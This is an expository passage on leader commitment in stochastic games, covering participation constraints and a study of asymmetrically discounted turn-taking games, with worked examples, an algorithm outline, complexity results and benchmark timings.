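After A, the follower stays only if the leader will choose rest with probability at least 1/2. After B, the follower stays even if the leader will always choose work. A leader who remembers the route expects 1 after A and 2 after B, or 1.5 on average. A leader without memory must use the same probabilities after both and averages at most 1, either by mixing equally or by always choosing work and letting the follower quit in A. A leader who remembers the route but can't randomise also gets only 1.

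*Planning with Participation Constraints* gives an approximation algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. In their second paper, Zhang and colleagues gave an exact polynomial-time algorithm for games with a finite horizon, which they later extended to followers with actions of their own. For discounted games without end, the second paper gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). No comparable result is known for games without end in which followers can do more than quit.

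### A patient leader and an impatient follower

So far, the leader and follower have used the same discount factor. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies turn-taking games in which every reward is a payment from the follower to the leader, and the leader is more patient. The game would be zero-sum if both used the same discount factor, but because they don't, both can gain by changing when payments occur.

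In their first example, the leader's discount factor is α = 0.9 and the follower's is β = 0.1. The follower can stay put at no cost or hand the move to the leader. The leader can then pay the follower 1 and return the move, or enter a final state where the follower pays 1 immediately and at every later step. Entering the final state as soon as possible is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 to the leader and costs the follower only 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/9, but the follower would still rather stay put.

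The leader can solve this by committing to return the move with probability 10/19 each time. The follower then loses nothing on average by handing over the move, so is willing to do it, and the leader expects about 6.6. If the leader can also pay the follower to cooperate, 1/9 at the start is enough, and the leader gets 9 − 1/9, about 8.9.

A single payment at the start always costs the leader the least. A payment of 1 made two steps later would cost the leader 0.81 but be worth only 0.01 to the follower.

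Bahmani and colleagues assume that the follower accepts or rejects the whole plan at the start and can't leave later. The plan therefore has to satisfy only one incentive constraint, which makes an exact algorithm possible:

1. Solve the zero-sum game with discount factor β. Its value is what the follower expects to pay after rejecting the plan.
2. Find the plan that maximises the leader's total if the follower cooperates completely, breaking ties in the follower's favour. If the follower pays no more under this plan than after rejecting it, stop. Otherwise, the leader could make up the difference with an initial payment.
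3. Work out how long it may be worth departing from this plan to reduce the initial payment. Suppose an action would save S and cost the leader C if taken immediately. At step k, it saves βᵏS and costs αᵏC, so it is worthwhile only if S/C > (α/β)ᵏ.
4. Use a linear program to choose the best actions for the steps when departures may still be worthwhile, and follow the plan from step 2 afterwards.

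If no ratio S/C exceeds 1,000, departures stop being worthwhile after four steps when the two discount factors are 0.9 and 0.1, but after 73 steps when they are 0.55 and 0.5.

The resulting strategy is time-dependent. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the problem is in UP ∩ coUP if 1/(α/β − 1) is at most polynomial in the input size. UP is the class of problems in NP for which a "yes" answer has exactly one valid proof, and coUP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. The first step of the algorithm is the only one not known to take polynomial time, so the problem is no harder than solving an ordinary turn-taking discounted game. For a fixed β, strategy iteration completes the first step in polynomial time too.

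Requiring a stationary strategy makes the problem NP-hard, even with payments. The proof uses α/β = 2 and a game built from a 3SAT formula. In the states that represent "x" and "not x", departing from the plan saves the leader six times what it loses, before discounting. Paths through the variables reach these states at step 2, where discounting reduces the ratio to 6/4 and the leader wants to depart. Paths through the clauses reach them at step 3, where the ratio is 6/8 and the leader doesn't. A stationary leader can choose correctly on every path only if the two kinds of path use different states, which is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. If the leader can't offer payments, finding an optimal commitment is NP-hard for both stationary and time-dependent strategies.

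In tests on games adapted from standard benchmarks, the algorithm solved one with 209,307 states in under nine minutes. It solved another with 120,402 states in just over eight minutes when the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.1. With factors of 0.55 and 0.5, the linear program had to cover 35 steps, and the algorithm exceeded the ten-minute limit.
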